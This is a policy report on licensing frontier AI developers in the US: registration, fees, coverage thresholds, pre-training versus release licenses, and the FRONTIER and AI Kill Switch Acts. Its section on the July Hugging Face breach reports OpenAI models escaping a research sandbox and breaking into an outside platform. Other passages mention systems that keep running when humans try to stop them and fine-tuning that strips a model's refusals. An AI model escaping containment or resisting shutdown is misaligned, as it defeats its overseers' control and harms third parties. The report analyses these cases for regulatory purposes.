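# Licensing frontier AI developers: registration, fees, safety inspection and shutdown powers

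## What a license would require, and what exists in December 2026

Under proposals to license frontier AI developers, a company would need government permission to train, use or release the most capable AI models. The government could attach conditions to that permission, inspect the company for compliance, and withdraw the permission if the company broke them. The United States already regulates new medicines, airliners and nuclear power stations in roughly this way. As of December 2026, however, no American statute written for AI requires official consent before a model is released. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and in some cases to register or hire an auditor.

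### Frontier models and the case for permission first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines it more carefully as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks, so the definition excludes a system that only designs toxic molecules, however dangerous. The definition includes the word "could" because developers have to take many of the precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a statute. Most American legislators have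 since used a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set it at 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion.

The United States usually deals with risky products through liability, in which a court makes the company pay if its product hurts somebody. This works well enough when the harm is limited, a court can trace its cause, and the company has the money. Frontier AI bills address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large property damage from one incident. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. An incident far above that threshold could cost more than the developer owns, and a company that could never pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it.

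Anderljung and colleagues added technical reasons. A new model can have dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted or noticed, so a developer may not know what it is releasing. Safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking unauthorized actions) are hard to make reliable once the model is in wide use. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained network), or a thief copies them, no later order can recover every copy. A check before release is therefore more useful than the same check afterwards. Some of the risk arises even earlier, when a company runs a model on its own systems before releasing it or without ever releasing it.

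However, a licensing office must decide what counts as safe enough for a technology that changes faster than rules do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. Anderljung and colleagues themselves named licensing as only one option among several, and warned of both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. Much of the disagreement is about how good pre-release tests are, because delaying a release does little for safety if the tests miss most dangerous capabilities.

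### Five rungs, from disclosure to license

The instruments under discussion, from least to most strict, are disclosure, registration, compliance audits, approval of each model, and licensing of the company. They differ in how much work they require of the developer and, more importantly, in who has to act first and who has to prove what.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and address severe risks. Each developer writes its own framework, and so chooses the standard it must meet. If a developer breaks its commitments, the state has to discover the violation and prove it in court.

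Registration requires a developer to file information and stay on an official list, but the government does not judge safety before accepting the filing. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November. The government can use the register to see which developers to watch. It can also charge them a cost-recovery fee, which covers the regulator's spending and is not meant to raise revenue or to deter. An official can easily prove that a company failed to file, but a company can register without having to show whether its model is dangerous.

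Illinois SB 315 requires third-party compliance audits, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers events up to June 2026. The auditor checks whether the developer keeps the commitments in its own framework, and the developer must open its records for this check. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company that commits to little can pass every year.

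No American AI law requires government approval of each model. The familiar example of such approval is the process for new drugs, in which the manufacturer submits its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI developer's application would probably be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer would have to persuade the government, which would refuse approval if the evidence were inconclusive.

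A company license covers the organization as well as its products. The operator of an American nuclear reactor holds a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews staff, security and procedures as well as the reactor itself. An AI license would come with inspections, in which an official or a government-authorized inspector would examine the developer's models, records, staff and premises. A developer denied approval for one model could still sell its others, but a developer that lost its license would have to stop whatever the license covered.

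Disclosure, registration and compliance audit differ from approval and licensing in what happens when the regulator does nothing, whether because it has too few staff or because it cannot make up its mind. The developer can still release its model under the first three, but must wait under approval or a license. A slow regulator therefore leaves the public exposed to risk in the first case and delays the developer in the second, which explains much of why each side fights so hard over the step from audit to approval.

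Two devices in the current bills do not fit neatly on any rung. The first is the emergency order, a time-limited government order to restrict or suspend a model because of an imminent danger. It can stop a model as completely as a refusal of approval can, but the government has to act first, and under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer contested it. The second is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that holds a government license, the only license in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the very largest developers to retain an IVO. Beyond auditing compliance, the IVO would judge whether the developer's measures are adequate, meaning whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An approving agency would have to answer much the same question. But the developer could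 release the model without waiting for the IVO's answer, and an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk could only refer the matter to the Secretary, within 72 hours.

### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

Licensing entered American politics with support from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. That September two members of the subcommittee, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published between the hearing and the framework, proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration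 and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to ensure that developers comply. Licensing was one option for ensuring compliance, and a milder one was a supervisory authority that could find and punish violations.

California's SB 1047, the first serious attempt at a strong state law, would have placed duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to CSIS, legislators then asked for less. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown duty. California legislators added a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, but removed it before Newsom signed the bill that September. New York legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after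 fierce opposition. The federal government, meanwhile, turned against regulation in general. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The question of licensing reopened in 2026, partly because of Claude Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Anthropic gave only restricted access to it in April. The White House then briefly considered requiring a review before release, but the June executive order set up only a voluntary one.

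The second was an accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, on July 23, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, linked the bill to the breach in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, saying that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The simplest kind of license, which only requires approval before release, would not have applied because OpenAI had not released the model. The breach supports the broader kind of license, which also covers internal use.

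### Where each instrument stands

The table lists the main instruments and the highest rung that each one reaches.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Registration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted by October 2026 | Compliance audit |
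| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement of them since August 2026 | Registration |
| China's filing rules for generative AI | In force since August 15, 2023 | Registration in form, approval in practice |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in House committee; redraft announced November 19 | Compliance audit, plus IVOs and emergency orders |
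| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in House Homeland Security Committee | Disclosure (incident reports to government), plus shutdown orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders-Casar) | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 | None: a ban and a pause |

China comes closest to requiring approval. To offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. This is formally registration, but in practice the company has to wait while the authorities test the service before accepting the filing. The rules do not cover training or internal use, and much of the assessment concerns political content, so they are a weaker precedent for a safety license than they may seem.

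In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission when its model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, and must then assess and reduce that risk, but it does not need the Commission's consent. CSIS judges the European regime to be broader than any American state law in the models, risks and harms it covers, but finds that the AI Act does not require third-party evaluation. Illinois, whose law is otherwise narrower, does require an audit.

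The two remaining federal bills take other approaches. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, but it would not require anyone to show beforehand that a system is safe. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar goes much further. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligence, which it defines by abilities such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when a human tries to stop it. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. That agency's requirements are undecided. A license would be one natural choice, and the pause would give developers a strong reason to accept some set of requirements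 quickly.

### The redrafted FRONTIER Act and the fight over state law

Whether any of these bills becomes law depends heavily on preemption, Congress's power to override state law with federal law. AI companies have sought a single national rule for years. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that one would produce about $600 billion in federal savings through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

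Federal attempts to block state AI laws have mostly gone badly so far. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress through Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from part of a federal broadband program. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. No court had settled the question by the end of November.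 Colorado had already replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any judge ruled on the suits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought.

The administration has had more success with pressure that lacks legal force. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary.

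In Congress, the preemption clause has narrowed with each draft. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, that bill has a narrower preemption clause with no time limit. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It would leave in place laws of general application, rules for those who deploy and use AI, and protections for minors. It would preempt the frontier AI laws of California,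 New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office named as the target.

Critics found two gaps in the July text. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties that are supposed to replace state law. If a court struck down the transparency sections, state law would stay preempted with no federal rule to replace it.

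On November 19, after the election, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of the bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the new version would turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override only weaker state laws. This would remove most of the danger that the LessWrong essay described, since any state duty is stronger than none. But it raises the question of who decides whether a state law that differs from the federal one in several respects is more protective. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. As of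 November 29 she had not released the bill text.

The change from a ceiling to a floor may be the most important part of the redraft for licensing. The June draft would have stopped a state from requiring approval of new models. The July bill leaves this unclear. Approval is not among its three forbidden areas, but a court might well treat the testing and filing that go with it as forbidden obligations. Under a floor, a state could make its licensing requirements as strict as its legislature and the Constitution allowed.

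The election made such a floor more likely to pass the House but did less for its chances of becoming law. Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Most bills still need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including roughly 31 and 11 Republicans. In his legislative framework of March 2026, President Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a federal floor that allows stricter state laws. The bill would therefore lose more than one vote if it lost Obernolte. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026)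 reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3 has to start again.

Other Democrats also have plans. Rep. Ted Lieu, who was elected chair of the House Democratic caucus on November 18, wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before January and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a floor. Rep. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Of the plans for the new Congress, Khanna's is the closest to a license, because a system can only be unauthorized if someone has the power to authorize it. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues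 expect that states may act faster than Congress.

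## Deciding which developers and models need a license

A licensing law has to specify which companies need a license and whether they need it before training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. Each decision limits the other. The law can require a license before training if the threshold is based on spending or computation, because a company knows its budget and the planned size of a training run in advance. A threshold based on the model's capabilities can't be applied that early, because nobody can measure them until the model exists.

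### What the current tests count

The frontier AI laws and bills of the past two years use coverage tests to assign duties such as reporting and auditing, and a licensing bill would probably borrow from them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers of large developer, both assessed over the previous 36 months. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) bases coverage on what the computing power would cost rather than on a number of operations.

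| Instrument | Test for the model | Test for the company | How the test can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations in training | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | California reassesses its definitions every year |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | The Commission can amend the threshold |
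| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 operations, including later modification | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Commerce can only raise the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Same | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Same |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing power, at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year; the company must offer it to third parties | Homeland Security updates the definitions every year |

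The posted text of the FRONTIER Act has "10✖26" where it evidently means 10^26. Read literally, the threshold would be 260 operations.

The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer can work out before a run begins whether it will cross the threshold. But Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for setting the threshold at 10^26, and points out that the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Although the test was meant for a handful of models, the research organization Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

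*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers the best defense of such a crude measure. It argues that computation and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, and that a mistake does little harm when the duty is only to register. A company that registers unnecessarily loses some time on paperwork. The second point is much weaker for a license, since a company covered by mistake would have to stop and wait for permission.

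Revenue tests spare small companies and are easy to check against accounts, but they measure sales, which have little to do with how dangerous a company's model is. They can also lag behind a company's growth. SB 53 counts gross revenue over the preceding calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would remain outside the large-developer category until January 2027. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports a worry that companies will stay just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid crossing $500 million. The FRONTIER Act makes it harder to avoid a revenue threshold this way, because it adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates.

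A test based on AI spending can identify a company before it has any customers, while it is still building up to something large. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating companies based on a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason to test the company rather than the model: many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, even though those models were plainly at the frontier. But a spending test misses a dangerous model that is built cheaply. It can also catch a company that spends heavily on harmless systems, unless the law also requires a qualifying model, as the FRONTIER Act does.

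The Kill Switch Act measures training cost at the market price of cloud computing, so a company with its own data centers cannot avoid the threshold by reporting a lower internal cost. But cloud prices fall as chips improve. If the price halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so the threshold measured in operations doubles without any decision by the regulator.

Measured capability is the criterion closest to a safety law's purpose. The EU uses it in part. A developer above 10^25 operations can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* notes that the European authorities can also designate individual models below the line based on their capabilities. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a capability-based definition. Such a definition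 would be only as reliable as the tests used to apply it, and developers would not know until late in a model's development whether the law covered it.

### Three companies under the same tests

Three invented companies show how much the choice matters. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million at cloud prices.

- A large laboratory has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It had $20 billion in revenue from its models last year and $35 billion over 36 months, in which it spent $50 billion on AI.
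- A newcomer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spent $3 billion of its investors' money on AI over 36 months. It has no revenue.
- A modifier has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can copy) that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It used another 2 × 10^24, at a cost of $2 million, to fine-tune the model, and in doing so removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. It had $30 million in revenue last year and $60 million over 36 months, and spent $40 million on AI in that period.

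| Test | Laboratory | Newcomer | Modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Not a large developer |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered once it offers the model in the EU | Probably not, if only its own operations count |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Frontier developer at most |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered: no revenue | Not covered: too little revenue |

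The laboratory is covered under every test. The newcomer is more worrying. Its model is twice the size of the American legislators' threshold, and it has spent three times the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer. It falls outside that category only because it has no revenue. Under the July text, it would have to publish a report when it released the model and report critical incidents, and the government could issue an emergency order against it. It would not need a safety framework or an audit. If Congress required licenses only for large developers, the newcomer could train and release its model without one.

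Changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act's test would bring the newcomer in, but it would also make the modifier a large developer, since its $60 million in revenue exceeds $50 million. Many ordinary software companies that had trained or adapted a large enough model would become large developers too. Dropping the revenue condition and keeping the $1 billion spending condition would work better for a license. It would cover the newcomer, which spends enough to be able to afford an application, and would still leave out small companies.

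The modifier's model may be the most dangerous of the three because it no longer refuses harmful requests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, so a law that counted only the modifier's own work would not cover it. The FRONTIER Act adds the original run to any later modification, so the modifier's model counts as 3.02 × 10^26 operations and qualifies as a frontier model. It is less clear that the modifier qualifies as a frontier developer, which the bill defines as an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. New York's legislature first took a different approach and covered distilled models, smaller ones that developers train to imitate a larger one. In March 2026, it removed that provision and a $100 million cost floor to match California's language.

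Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model they name and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But an order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It probably would not bind an independent company that had downloaded the weights months earlier.

One alternative is to license everyone who holds the weights. Anderljung and colleagues cite the Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent. It requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous biological agents to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. This is practical for a few hundred laboratories but hardly for a file that anyone can download. It is more realistic to require a license when the original developer decides to publish the weights, because there is still only one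 company to license. The FRONTIER Act already lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A licensing law could require permission at the same point, and the applicant would have to show how the model behaves after its safeguards have been deliberately removed.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the yearly reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. If the yearly factor is r, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t after t years.

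| Years from now | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A capability now at the American threshold would fall below the European one, which is ten times lower, in about 25 months at the slower rate and in less than seven months at the faster rate. Three years of 60-fold annual progress would be extraordinary, and the bottom right figure is best read as a reason not to rely on any fixed number. Even the slowest estimate is fast by the standards of legislation, but a regulator with the power to revise the threshold every year could keep up with it.

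Lowering the threshold would work only for a time. *The Closing Window* points out that as training requires less computation, it becomes possible to train dangerous models on small clusters of chips that no government monitors. A computation threshold would become useless if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model. Well before that, each reduction would extend licensing to more university groups and small firms whose models pose no serious risk.

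Developers can also shift computation from training to inference, which means running the finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none counts inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or the developer samples many answers. A licensing office could not simply add inference to the total before training, because customers decide later how much to buy.

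Given all this, it is surprising that the FRONTIER Act would only let the thresholds rise. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the figures for computation, revenue and spending at least every two years and could raise them, which could remove companies from the regime. Lowering them to add companies would take a new act of Congress. The bill gives no reason for this, but the likely one is fear that the regime would grow by itself, because cheaper chips bring more developers across the 10^26 threshold each year and inflation brings more across the dollar thresholds.

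This makes sense if the law is meant to cover whichever few models lead the field, but much less if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when better models appear. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must take algorithmic efficiency into account. Yet even at the slowest estimated rate, the computation needed for a given capability would fall ninefold between two reviews, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response. The European Commission can adjust its threshold for this reason, and the Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to update its definitions annually, in either direction. A licensing system would need the same flexibility, preferably with the European power to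 designate a single model that falls below the threshold.

### Before training, before internal use, or before release

A license to release a model is the easiest kind to run, because the regulator has a finished model to test and a company can hardly hide an unlicensed release. S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, comes close to this. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with its requirements, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. A release license also has to define release. The FRONTIER Act treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A launch to a few selected customers would count, but access for outside testers would not.

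Anderljung and colleagues argued that a release license may not be enough for models that can cause large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model, or an employee can leak it, before its release. Developers also use models internally and give them to paid testers well before launch, and may never release some of them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested adding a development license, which might require a company to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses risks before each new training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favors authorization before training because of the risk of theft, and proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining the scheme.

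A regulator cannot test a model before it exists, and because some capabilities appear suddenly during training, it could only guess at them in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft, avoids this problem by splitting the decision into stages. Before training, the developer submits the model's details, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and the regulator verifies the safety and security measures. During training, the developer and regulator agree on the requirements the model must meet for release and the experiments that will show whether it meets them. The developer runs those experiments once the model is finished.

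I find no answer to the objection if a training license is supposed to certify the model, but it does not have to.

A regulator that licenses training runs can judge the developer's precautions, all of which exist before the run begins. Experimental aircraft, another of Anderljung and colleagues' examples, fly under a special certificate and restrictions while their builders are still finding out how they perform. But before training, the regulator can learn little about how dangerous the finished model will be, so it would still have to make another decision later. Requiring a license for training would also delay harmless runs, including those for safety research.

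A license for internal use falls between these two stages and is the hardest to define. Internal use matters because, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and may let these models change the company's code or launch new training runs. Engineers can alter these systems continuously, so there is no launch date on which to apply for permission. California and New York laws cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that neither defines key terms such as "extensively". S. 2938 has no means of enforcement against a system that stays inside the company.

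It is open to dispute whether the EU AI Act covers a general-purpose model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes one reading in which the act applies only after the developer places the model on the market. The paper favors another reading, in which a model counts as placed on the market once a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service internally. A licensing law could avoid this dispute by tying the requirement to what the developer lets the model do, such as reach the internet, change production code or start a training run.

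### The Hugging Face breach

A release license would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face because the model was unreleased, so the break-in is a useful test of the other options. POLITICO (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated research environment.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the breach either. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill applies to systems that a company offers to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the government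 would still have to show that OpenAI offered the system to third parties.

The FRONTIER Act is broader. Its emergency orders could restrict development and internal use, and it would require the independent assessors of very large developers to consider the risks of internal use. Neither provision would have required OpenAI to get permission before the test.

Even an internal-use license could have failed here if it exempted research, because OpenAI was testing the model and had not put it to work. But a law that forbade testing until the finished model had a license would be circular, since the regulator needs test results to decide whether to grant one. A development license would avoid this problem because the regulator could approve the sandbox and the limits on network access before the company tested the model for dangerous abilities. This would have prevented the breach only if an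 inspector had found the weakness that OpenAI missed.

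## Registering developers and charging fees

New York opened a registration portal for frontier developers on November 10, 2026. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until January 1, 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois will require a similar filing starting the same day, and the FRONTIER Act would add a federal one. The three texts share so much wording that a company could prepare most of each filing from the same documents.

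### What goes into a filing

The federal version of developer registration is in section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer provides information including its identity, every name under which it does business, and the addresses of its principal place of business and each office in the United States.

Reporting ownership takes more work because a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. This means looking past nominees and shell companies to whoever really holds the stake. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, so an investor with 30% would be listed while the company was private but not after it went public. The bill gives no reason for the difference, but the likely one is that securities law already makes large shareholders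 of public companies disclose their stakes.

The last items are a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact. The primary contact must answer inquiries under the Act. None of the three has to understand the company's models or have the authority to stop one.

The developer renews the statement every year. It must renew sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or if the reported information changes materially.

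The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, has the same fields as New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, except that the developer lists its offices in Illinois. One state copied almost all of this from the other. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

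| | FRONTIER Act | Illinois | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filing | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Recipient | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Regular renewal | Every year | Every year | Every two years |
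| Costs the fee covers | The registry | The whole Act, plus past deficits | The whole RAISE Act |

The 90 days in the federal bill matter because neither state's registration section has a grace period. Both states define a large developer by its revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in December 2027 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, and may not operate its frontier model in either state that day without a filing, so it would have to register before its accountants had closed the books for 2027.

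The Illinois schedule is also odd, because large developers must register in January 2027 but do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. In the year between, the agency will have a list of companies but no frameworks, although it will receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use.

### New York's portal and the office behind it

The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November, describes three steps for registering. The developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the disclosure statement. It must then submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the office applies that schedule from the start, the summary for the first quarter of 2027 will be due on April 30.

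The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) reads these filings. It is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire on September 21, seven weeks before the portal opened. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) identifies the hire as deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

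New York's state budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. The money is for computer systems and a compliance team. The state had not announced the team's final size, and a spokesperson declined to explain how it would act against a company that fails to register, The Paypers reported.

This is probably enough for a registry, since a handful of officials can check whether forms are complete and follow up with companies that have not sent one. New York has not given DIGIT the separate job of judging whether a frontier model is safe. A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

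### A list of companies, with no models on it

None of the three registration sections requires a developer to name any of its models. A company would fill in the same fields whether it had one frontier model or a dozen, and releasing another would not change its entries. Yet all three sections require a developer to renew its registration when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, so an official could learn that a model had been sold without having known it existed.

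The states can fix this without new legislation. Under both statutes, the filing must contain all the information the office requires, so DIGIT or the Illinois agency could add a field for models. The federal bill is less flexible. The Under Secretary would prescribe the form and manner of the filing, but the bill lists the contents, so a developer could object to anything extra.

Under all three texts, a developer must publish a transparency report on its own website when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, so there may never be a report on a model that the company trains and uses only internally.

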